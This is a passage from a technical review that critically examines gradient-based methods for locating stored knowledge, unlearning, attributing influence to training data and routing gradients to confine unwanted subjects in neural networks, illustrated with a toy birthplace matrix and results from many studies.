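The revised version describes the joint loss as 14 times as large, but that figure compares it with the average individual loss, not the sum. Removing several parts should cause a larger loss than removing one, even if the parts don't compensate for each other. Still, no sorting run in the first version had more than six parts whose gradients ranked far above their effects. Six losses of 3.1 points would add up to less than 19, so addition alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 43.8.

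Ye's results don't contradict those of Molchanov and colleagues, who multiplied gradients by weights and predicted changes in loss. Ye used raw gradient size, which depends on how the weights are scaled, and looked at changes in accuracy on lists longer than those in training. The first version of Ye's paper extends its criticism to integrated gradients, but Ye did not test them. A network that can sort a new list must have learned a procedure, and Ye's experiment measures which parts that procedure needs, not which parts store information about a concept.

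### Gradients added up over training

A gradient taken on a trained model may be small because little error remains. In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) instead added up the size of each layer's gradients throughout training, then bypassed one layer at a time in the trained network. Bypassing the layers with the largest totals tended to reduce performance the most. The rank correlation was 0.62 for a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion weights and 0.83 for an image classifier.

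This doesn't mean large gradients made those layers important. When Ahmad and colleagues rescaled the gradients during training to be the same size in every layer, the late layers became even less important. They argue that the number of routes the error signal takes to a layer matters more than the signal's size. Early layers receive error signals through all the layers above them, while the last layers receive them through only a few.

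To test this, they trained an eight-layer model that ran each of its last four layers several times in a row with the same weights. The error signal then had many more routes to the repeated layers, and those layers became more important than the early ones. But the repeated layers also did more of the model's forward computation, which could be why they became more important.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) investigated where an image classifier stores memorized labels. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, chosen at random, which the classifier could learn only by memorizing them. Across the layers, the mislabelled images contributed about as much gradient as the other 90% combined. No layer received much more gradient from them than from the correctly labelled images, so the gradients did not show that a particular layer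 was doing the memorizing.

Maini and colleagues then reset one layer at a time to its untrained weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the memorized wrong labels. Many layers had therefore received large gradients from the mislabelled images even though the network didn't need those layers for memorizing the images. The original layers could still have stored some of the same information, since the test shows only that the other layers stored enough to produce the labels.

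### Parts that matter to every task

Even if a gradient-based score finds parts that a model needs for a task, the model may need the same parts for everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models of 2 to 4 billion weights, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each example, they used a form of integrated gradients to choose the top 10% of components. They defined a task's *circuit* as the components chosen for at least half of its examples.

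They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs, and once with individual MLP neurons. *Reuse* is the share of the parts chosen for a single example that belong to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's:

| Parts in the circuit | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
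| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than removing random components of the same types. A comparison with random components would therefore have made these circuits look meaningful, even though they were hardly specific to their tasks. The neurons were much more specific, but few recurred across examples.

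In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. A whole MLP contains thousands of neurons and may store information about many subjects, so removing it could harm every task even if it stores something specific to each. The small gap shows that the method can't isolate a task at this scale, but the MLPs may still store information about it. The neurons' specificity doesn't prove storage either, since a readout can also be specific to one task.

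Changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the search with a method that passes a different kind of signal backwards through the model. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the *same* task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits that integrated gradients found for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

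### Curvature and memorized text

The size of a gradient is a single number, but a collection of gradients also shows which weights tend to act together. The Fisher scores for individual weights are the diagonal of a matrix that contains this information. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures *curvature*, or how strongly the model's predictions respond, on average over the data, when the weights move in that direction.

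Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to separate memorized text from more general abilities. The full Fisher matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so they used an approximation. For each weight matrix, they calculated

A = average of xxᵀ

G = average of δδᵀ

where x is the matrix's input and δ is the error signal at its output. Multiplying an eigenvector of G by an eigenvector of A, as an outer product, gives a direction in weight space. Its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. To compute δ, they sampled labels from the model's own predictions.

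In the toy matrix of birthplaces, suppose 99% of the data are about Zhu, whose input is (1, 1), and 1% are about Ruiz, whose input is (1, −1). With a squared-error loss, the curvature along the direction that stores Zhu's birthplace is 99 times the curvature along Ruiz's. If we keep only the high-curvature direction, the top row of the matrix becomes 1.5 and 1.5, and the bottom row 0.5 and 0.5. The new matrix still gives (3, 1), or Shanghai, for Zhu, but it gives (0, 0) for Ruiz. The original matrix stored both birthplaces equally well, and the curvature differed only because more of the data were about Zhu.

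Memorized text tends to lie in low-curvature directions when researchers average curvature over many examples. Curvature can be very high for a single memorized passage, because a small change to the weights may stop the model from reciting it. But each passage depends on different directions, so averaging dilutes their effects. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every example averages 1.

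Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model recited 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On famous quotations that they had not used to choose the edit's settings, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Balanced Subnet, a method that trains on examples of the text to be removed, left it at 60%. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

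Its effect on other abilities depended on how much they relied on specific information:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

These results are good evidence that curvature separates recitation from logical reasoning, but recalling facts falls between the two. Accuracy changed little on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies. This fits the toy example, in which the rarely used fact disappears first.

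The losses in arithmetic are harder to explain. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized directions that the model rarely uses for other text. A low-curvature direction may therefore contain part of a precise procedure rather than a memory.

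A simpler edit also weakens the case for gradients in particular. It removed each matrix's weakest directions, judged by the weights alone. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced recitation of the training passages to 3.0% and of the quotations to 17.5%, with slightly less damage to perplexity than the curvature-based edit. In a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the model still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature-based edit and 39.6% after the simpler one. Merullo and colleagues also used memorized passages to decide which layers to edit, so the procedure depended partly on knowing what to remove.

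### Which data, and which layer

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix of each layer exactly in small networks. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all of its accuracy on the photographs but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the two kinds of image.

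The separation also depends on the data used to measure curvature. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues got a clear separation in one of the later layers when they used only correctly labelled images, but a much weaker one when they included the mislabelled images. The same happened when they measured curvature across all layers together. The method therefore works best when researchers already know which examples the network had to memorize, which they seldom do for a language model.

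Removing low-curvature directions can reveal abilities that memorization had hidden. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. The models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at this as they memorized the rules in their training data. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of one MLP restored about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. Doing the same to the attention weights in that layer only made the model worse.

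This is evidence that the MLP's low-curvature directions held information about the memorized rules. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish the edit from unlearning because it gives no way to choose which memorized examples the network forgets. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

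## Gradients used to choose weights to unlearn and examples to train on

Unlearning has to remove particular information and leave the rest, so many methods begin by choosing which weights to change, often using gradients. Researchers also use gradients to choose training examples that will teach a model a particular skill. Both practices assume that gradients reveal content, so a weight with a large gradient on pictures of cats should matter to what the network knows about cats, and two examples with similar gradients should teach similar things.

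### Choosing weights by gradient size

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, proposed a method of this kind for image classifiers and image generators. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the data that the network should forget. It then builds a *saliency mask*, a selection of the weights with the largest gradients:

mask = 1 if |gradient| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

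Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold γ to the median, so the mask covers half the weights. To make a classifier forget, they give each unwanted image a random wrong label and train on these images, along with correctly labelled images from the rest of the data. Only the weights in the mask can change.

In the toy matrix of birthplaces, such a mask can fail to distinguish Zhu from Ruiz. Suppose training stopped slightly early, with 1.8 and 1 in the top row and 1.9 and −1 in the bottom row. The outputs are (2.8, 0.9) for Zhu and (0.8, 2.9) for Ruiz, so the error signal is (−0.2, −0.1) for both. In the top row, Zhu's gradients are −0.2 and −0.2, and Ruiz's are −0.2 and 0.2. The bottom row has the same pattern at half the size. The two people's gradients differ only in sign, and the mask depends only on size, so a mask of half the weights selects the top row for both. The update does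 depend on sign, so a step on Zhu changes both top weights equally and leaves Ruiz's output unchanged. Ruiz's output would also be unchanged without a mask.

On a small image classifier, Fan and colleagues judged unlearning by how closely the result matched a network retrained without the unwanted images. When the network had to forget a random 10% of its training images, the average gap over four measures was 1.15 percentage points with SalUn and 7.15 with random labels alone. This suggests that restricting the update helps, but updating a random half of the weights might have helped as much. They did try a random mask on an image generator. In their sample images, a generator trained with the random mask to forget airplanes produced noise when asked for an airplane and worse pictures of some other things, while one trained with the saliency mask had neither problem.

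### The same update with different masks

In July 2026, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran the missing comparison for classifiers. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and two collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as cats and frogs, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones. They made the network forget one class at a time, for ten classes in each collection, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The starting network, loss, learning rate and training schedule stayed the same, and only the set of weights that could change differed:

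- *Saliency mask:* the half with the largest gradients on the forgotten class.
- *Random mask:* the same number of weights, chosen at random.
- *No mask:* all the weights.
- *Fisher mask:* the half with the largest average squared gradients, the empirical Fisher scores.
- *Early-layer mask:* every weight before the last block of layers, which is about a quarter of the total.

They then tried to recover the forgotten class from the network's features, which are its activations just before the final layer. They averaged the features of five images from the class and checked how many other images from it they could recognize by their closeness to that average:

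| Weights that could change | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Early-layer mask | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Network retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two methods are equivalent, so Habbati and colleagues set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and tested whether the true difference lay within it. On CIFAR-10, using a saliency mask, a random mask, a Fisher mask or no mask gave equivalent results within that margin. Saliency also had no consistent advantage when the mask size varied from 10% to 70% of the weights, though that check used only three classes.

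The CIFAR-100 column is less conclusive. The retrained network had never seen the forgotten class, but it scored about the same as the networks that had unlearned it, so this test can barely detect leftover information. Results also varied so much between classes that most pairs of masks were neither clearly different nor clearly equivalent. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to settle these comparisons. A probe on the same features gave less variable results, which differed by at most 0.6 points between masks.

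### A wrong answer from a network that still has the concept

After unlearning with the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask, the network never gave the forgotten class, cats, as its answer. But on CIFAR-10, five pictures were enough to recognize the class more than 90% of the time. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss that the network had not forgotten cats completely.

This can happen because the training objective requires only wrong labels. Suppose a network places all cat pictures close together in its feature space, and its final layer labels that region "cat". The network can satisfy the objective by relabelling the region "dog" without moving the pictures. Habbati and colleagues found a similar pattern with each of these three choices of weights. The network assigned most images of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to the same wrong class, and the images still formed a compact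 cluster. In the retrained network, the cluster had mostly disappeared.

Even so, a probe on the retrained network recognized 91.8% of the images from the missing CIFAR-10 class, compared with 98.0% after SalUn. Features that a network learns from dogs and horses evidently help to separate cats too, so only accuracy above the retrained network's is evidence of leftover information. After SalUn, accuracy was higher than the retrained network's by about 6 points with the probe and about 52 points in the test with five pictures.

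### Why the choice of mask made no difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to where the gradients are concentrated. Before they applied any mask, the last two blocks and the final layer had about 92% of the gradient energy (the sum of the squared gradients) on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. A random half of the weights keeps roughly the same proportions, so every update mostly changes the late layers. Gradients on the classes the network was supposed to keep had much the same distribution, so this distribution did not show where the forgotten class was stored.

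Part of this concentration arises because the last block and final layer contain about 75% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, they received about 83% of the gradient energy. Gradient energy per weight is much less concentrated in the late layers than the 92% figure suggests.

Habbati and colleagues also argue that the masks are not specific to a class. They divide the number of weights that two masks share by the number in either mask, which gives ⅓ for two random halves. Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes scored 0.397. Their specificity index rescales this so that chance becomes 0 and identical masks become 1:

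(0.397 − ⅓) / (1 − ⅓) ≈ 0.10

The index ranged from 0.09 to 0.11 over both collections and all seeds, which means that the masks for two classes are largely different. They share about 57% of their weights, when chance alone would give 50%. The differences are not just noise, because masks computed from the same CIFAR-10 images with scrambled labels share about 81%. A mask therefore depends a good deal on which images produced it. The paper instead interprets the low index as weak class specificity, because a mask overlaps just as much with one computed from the retained data. The better argument against saliency is that replacing such a mask with a random one changed so little. The Fisher mask adds less to this argument, because it shared over 90% of its weights with the saliency mask.

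The early-layer mask tested the explanation by freezing the last block and the final layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so a network can stop predicting a class even when the layers with most of the gradient don't change. The error signal still passes back through the frozen layers, and the early layers learn to send them different activations. But on CIFAR-100, the five-picture test recovered 59.0% of the images, close to the original network's 67.9%. Changing the late layers lowered that figure to the level of a retrained network, but the probe still recognized the class about as well as it did with the early-layer mask. An audit that relied on the five-picture test would have passed SalUn on CIFAR-100, even though the probe found more of the class than in a retrained network.

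These experiments cover whole classes in one small type of image classifier. They don't test language models, and they don't contradict what Fan and colleagues found for image generators.

### When the location does matter

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes a controlled study in which changing random regions worked as well as changing the regions a localization method chose. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found the opposite when it removed information about particular people from models that process images and text. Updating the MLPs with the largest measured causal effects removed much of this information while preserving most of the rest. Updating the same number of random MLPs removed the information only by damaging what the model should have kept, and updating middle-ranked MLPs removed too little of it.

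In that study, causal tracing showed a strong peak at attention, but updating attention hardly reduced the information the model could output about the people, as we would expect if attention only read out that information. Boglioni and colleagues' experiments with planted details also suggest that location matters.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) separates the question of where a model stores something from the question of which weights an update should change. Many unlearning methods treat these as one question. The paper also considers whether the choice of weights should change as the update proceeds.

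### Maps that go out of date

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) examined that last question. Many methods identify the components behind a task and then train only those. This assumes that the components that matter before training will still matter afterwards.

They fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights on tasks such as arithmetic, Boolean logic and choosing pronouns, while also training them to keep answering school science questions well. At intervals, they measured the causal effect of each connection between components and added up how much these effects had changed since the start. The connections that mattered changed on every task, and those involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. This happened even when the model had already answered every training example correctly.

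Next, Chen and colleagues compared updating all the weights, only 800 components chosen from the original model, and 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training only 800 components worked better than training everything, but the chosen ones did no better than the random ones, so the benefit evidently came from changing fewer weights. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for the chosen components and between 72% and 75% for the random ones as their number varied from 500 to 4,000.

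Unlearning results for two kinds of task differed slightly:

| Task to unlearn | Components updated | Wrong answers on the unlearned task | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | Chosen | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| | Chosen | 95.5% | 36.7% |

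The chosen components beat the random ones by about 2 points on both measures for biology, and by less than 1 point for repeated sequences. Chen and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, which shift less, so an earlier localization of them remains useful. They believe this is why localization has looked so successful in knowledge editing and unlearning. Their explanation fits the shifts they measured, but an advantage of 2 points is small.

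A further experiment supports their point about timing. They fine-tuned the model, found the components that mattered at the end of fine-tuning, then returned to the original weights and trained only those components. This clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic. The method isn't practical, because the model must first be fine-tuned once to find which components to train.

Gradients may offer some of this foresight with less computation. When gradients had selected the components, the connections that mattered tended to change less during training. In one comparison, a gradient-based estimate and a learned mask gave nearly the same accuracy on arithmetic (73% and 74%), but the gradient-based estimate did better on choosing pronouns (91% versus 84%). A gradient gives the direction of the next update, so it should indicate which components training is about to change, whether or not they hold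 anything relevant yet.

### Scoring training examples

The same reasoning applies to training data. If one step on example z changes the weights by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

η × (gradient for z) · (gradient for z′)

The score is positive when a training step on z also helps with z′, and negative when it hurts performance on z′. TracIn, the method in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up these products over every training step that used z. Replaying a whole training run is rarely practical, so the usual version computes the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that this can make the estimates less accurate.

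In the toy matrix, each gradient is an outer product δxᵀ, and the dot product of two of them separates into two factors:

(δ · δ′) × (x · x′)

Two examples score high if they have similar inputs *and* similar error signals. Starting from zero weights, Zhu's error signal is (−3, −1), so two sentences with Zhu's input (1, 1) score 10 × 2 = 20. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on one should lower the loss on the other by about 0.2, and it actually falls by 0.198. A sentence about Ruiz, whose input is (1, −1), scores 6 × 0 = 0 with a sentence about Zhu, so a step on it doesn't change the loss on Zhu's sentence.

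Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in an image collection and scoring each example's influence on itself. They found more than 80% of the changed labels among the highest-scoring 20% of examples, while two competing methods found less than half. But the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so this test shows that mislabelled examples have large gradients. It doesn't show whether a high score between two different examples means they share any content.

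### Selecting examples for a skill

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to fine-tuning language models. Given a few examples of a target task, it searches about 270,000 instructions with answers and selects the 5% whose gradients are most similar to those of the examples.

LESS averages the gradient for an answer over its tokens. This average tends to be larger for short answers, so plain dot products favour them. LESS therefore uses *cosine similarity*, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of the two vectors so that their size has no effect. It also replaces each candidate example's gradient with the update that the Adam optimizer would make. To keep the vectors manageable, it briefly trains a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool, takes gradients only for the adapter's weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

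Xia and colleagues tested the selections with three models on three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), questions about a passage in various languages (TydiQA), and hard reasoning problems (BBH). In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, training on the selected 5% beat training on a random 5%, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and in five it also beat training on the whole pool. Selecting examples by their wording, or by the similarity of the model's activations, was much less effective.

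The LESS paper also claims that its method selects examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target, rather than ones that share surface features. Its main example is a question in Bengali about a passage. Methods that match words or activations selected Bengali examples of other tasks, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. But the answer to that English question was also a short phrase, like the target's, so a preference for answer format would have led to the same choice. The paper also found that a model with only 14 million weights selected useful data for larger models even though it could not solve the tasks itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that LESS detects skills.

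### Answer format and subject matter

Existing benchmarks can't easily settle the matter because format and content go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple-choice. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two in September 2026. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, questions about a passage, mathematics, science and computer code, and rewrote each in seven answer formats:

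- *Judgments:* true or false, and yes or no.
- *Choices among four options:* labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- *Structured text:* JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

This gave 35 datasets. They computed gradients on the answer tokens for 64 examples from each dataset. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs with one example from each. Noise in individual gradients lowers this average, so they divided it by the square root of c_A × c_B, where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each dataset. If the average similarity is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.10 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

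That is about what they found for different benchmarks with the same answer format. For the same benchmark in different classes of format, such as multiple choice and JSON, the similarity was close to 0. Pairs that shared neither benchmark nor class of format averaged −0.001, so sharing a subject added almost nothing. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early in pretraining to the end of instruction training.

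The two factors of the gradient may explain why. When two questions need a letter as the answer, both error signals push the model towards giving a letter, whatever the subject. Kim and colleagues left out the gradients of the input and output word tables so that shared answer words would not create the similarity directly. This doesn't remove every effect of shared words, because the error signal still passes through the output table to reach the earlier layers. But versions of a benchmark with answers labelled A–D and 1–4 also had similar gradients, even though their answers share no words.

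Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS had selected in the original study. None of the target benchmarks was in the pool, yet each selection was skewed towards its target's format. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as in the whole pool. Short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, and answers with step-by-step reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH. The BBH figure is ambiguous because step-by-step reasoning is both a format and part of the skill that the benchmark tests.

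Kim and colleagues accept that LESS improves benchmark scores and that matching the format can do so, but they dispute the explanation for LESS's gains. If a pool contained examples of the right skill mostly in the wrong format, LESS might not select them.

Their result also concerns whole subjects rather than single facts, because nearly all the pairs they averaged were different questions, and two trivia questions seldom depend on the same fact. A similarity near zero between two versions of a trivia benchmark means that gradient similarity is poor evidence that two sets of examples teach the same subject. The gradient on a question about Zhu may still be related to Zhu's birthplace.

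### From a concept back to the training data

TracIn and LESS start with an answer the model should give. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a concept inside an image classifier. Konz and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the concept in a hidden layer, then used another gradient-based attribution method to score how much each training image contributed to the probe's predictions. Their two concepts were snakes and a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area.

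Konz and colleagues removed the 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the classifiers and trained new probes. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones. They conclude that a concept develops from many examples and does not depend on a few special ones.

That may be right, but the probes weaken the evidence. Konz and colleagues removed images from the classifier's training data but not from the probe's, so each new probe still learned from pictures of snakes. The classifier that Habbati and colleagues retrained without a class shows that a probe can recognize images of something the network never saw in training. The unchanged accuracy could mean that the network learned about snakes from the remaining images, that general visual features were enough for the probe, or that the attribution method missed the images that mattered.

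*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It scores training examples by their influence on a direction inside the model, such as a probe's direction or a sparse autoencoder feature, rather than on a particular answer. The method finds the data behind unwanted behaviour about as well as standard influence methods, and a simplified version is more than ten times as fast. Starting from a concept might also make the scores depend less on answer format, because the error signal no longer begins at the answer tokens. A test like that of Kim and colleagues, with the same concept in several formats, would show whether it does.

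### How memorized text survives training

An example's gradient can help a model learn that example, but later updates may undo the change. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. They split an update's effect on a passage's loss into three factors: how sensitive the loss is to the weights, how large the update is, and how well the update's direction aligns with the passage's gradient.

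The agreement between a passage's gradient and the update that the passage itself would cause was the factor that separated memorized passages from others. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for those that occurred less often, and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. Updates from other text tended to work against the frequently repeated passages but hardly affected the rarer ones. Eichin and colleagues suggest that some text needs repetition because training keeps overwriting it. These figures are approximate because the researchers simulated the updates at saved checkpoints and estimated part of the optimizer's record.

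They also added up each weight's contribution to memorization and set the highest-scoring weights to zero. Many of these weights were in the input embeddings, but zeroing those damaged the model's general predictions as quickly as its memory. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the embeddings' high scores are a by-product of training and don't show that the embeddings cause memorization. When they excluded the embeddings, zeroing at most 0.02% of the weights stopped the model from reciting any of the sampled passages and changed its general predictions little.

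They take this as evidence that they found where the memories are. But most of the removed weights were in attention layers, while the agreement between passages and their own updates was strongest in the MLPs. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head stopped recitation. If one head is necessary for reciting many unrelated passages, it may well be a shared readout, with the passages themselves stored elsewhere.

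## Masking gradients to decide where a concept is stored

Instead of searching a trained network for a concept, researchers can choose in advance where to store it and let only the weights there learn from examples of the concept. Chang and colleagues did this with sentences and Boglioni and colleagues with personal details, both to check other methods. Developers could use the same technique to collect unwanted knowledge in one part of a network and then delete that part.

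### Two regions and two kinds of data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a general version of the technique:

1. Label some of the training examples as belonging to the target subject.
2. Reserve a region of the network for that subject, such as a few neurons in each layer.
3. Train on all the data, but block gradients so that the labelled examples change only the reserved region.
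4. Delete the region, then fine-tune briefly to repair any general damage.

A *stop-gradient* does the blocking. It passes a value forward unchanged but sends no error signal back. If h is a layer's output and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the network replaces h with

m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

The two terms add up to h, so the prediction stays the same. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the first term, so that example doesn't change the weights that produce an output with a mask of 0.

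Suppose two layers, P and Q, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. All their weights start at zero. As before, Zhu's name is (1, 1) and should give Shanghai, (3, 1), while Ruiz's name is (1, −1) and should give Cairo, (1, 3). In ordinary training, P and Q also receive the same error signal, so they get the same gradients and each learns half of both birthplaces. Deleting Q then halves the output for Zhu to (1.5, 0.5), which still points towards Shanghai.

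Now let sentences about Zhu update only Q, and sentences about Ruiz update only P. One step of size 0.5 on each person gives:

| Layer | Top row | Bottom row | Output for Zhu | Output for Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Q | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

Deleting Q now removes Shanghai and leaves Cairo intact. If the two names overlapped, as they would in a real network, Q would also affect the output for Ruiz. P would learn to rely on that contribution, so deleting Q would do some damage to the output for Ruiz.

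Cloud and colleagues masked gradients in a network that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. Digits 0–4 trained only the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 only the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers learned to reconstruct digits 5–9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The penalty probably mattered, because a network trained on only one group of digits could reconstruct the other group well. Features learned from some digits evidently describe other digits too, so blocking gradients alone may not keep information about one group out of the other group's numbers.

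### Examples that nobody labelled

Gradient routing is most useful when the labels are incomplete, because the reserved region can also store what the network learns from unwanted examples that nobody labelled. If the labels were complete, developers could leave the unwanted examples out of training.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of those stories had no label, deleting the reserved neurons made the model worse at forest stories than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did. This difference remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also raised the loss on other stories, and the loss rose further as they routed more data.

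In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on both virology and general text, and more on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology passages. Compared with before the deletion, the loss was still 0.182 higher on virology but only 0.032 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more than how to predict those words.

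Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. They propose that labelled examples first create useful features in the region, which then help predict similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

The two-layer network shows how this could work. Unlabelled sentences can update both layers, but once Q has learned Zhu's birthplace, an unlabelled sentence about Zhu produces no gradient in either layer because the output is already right. If labelled and unlabelled sentences instead arrive in random order from the start, in equal numbers, and the update steps are small, P ends up with a third of the association, because Q learns from every sentence and P from only half. If the labelled sentences were filtered out, P would learn the whole association from the unlabelled ones.

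Absorption requires the region to take part in predicting unlabelled examples. If Q were switched off for those sentences, the full error would remain and P would learn Shanghai. DEMix, an older modular design, has this weakness because its module for the target subject runs only on labelled examples. In the forest experiment, deleting that module didn't make the model worse at forest stories unless all of them were labelled.

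In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in a model with 800 million weights. They gave it separate small MLPs for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, then hid half of the labels. Unlabelled text passed through all the modules and could update everything. With the modules for the unwanted subjects removed, the model did as well on those subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. For filtering, and for adapters trained on the labelled text, the equivalent point was 85%. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption, but say this explanation still needs direct investigation.

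### Selective Gradient Masking

In an MLP, the stop-gradient disrupts learning in earlier layers by cutting off the error signal they would have received. It also fails to protect the MLP's second matrix. That matrix's gradient depends on its input and the error signal at its output, and blocking the signal at the neurons changes neither. Training on text about the target subject can therefore still update the second matrix, including the weights that belong to other neurons.

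Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025, avoids both problems. It runs backpropagation as usual, then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero just before the optimizer updates them. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
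| Labelled as the target subject | active | reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | set to zero | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | active | all weights |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine Spanish to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, deleting those heads and neurons left the model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. A model trained on text filtered to remove all the Spanish except the same 1% was clearly better at Spanish. The masked model was slightly worse at English, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of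 its training.

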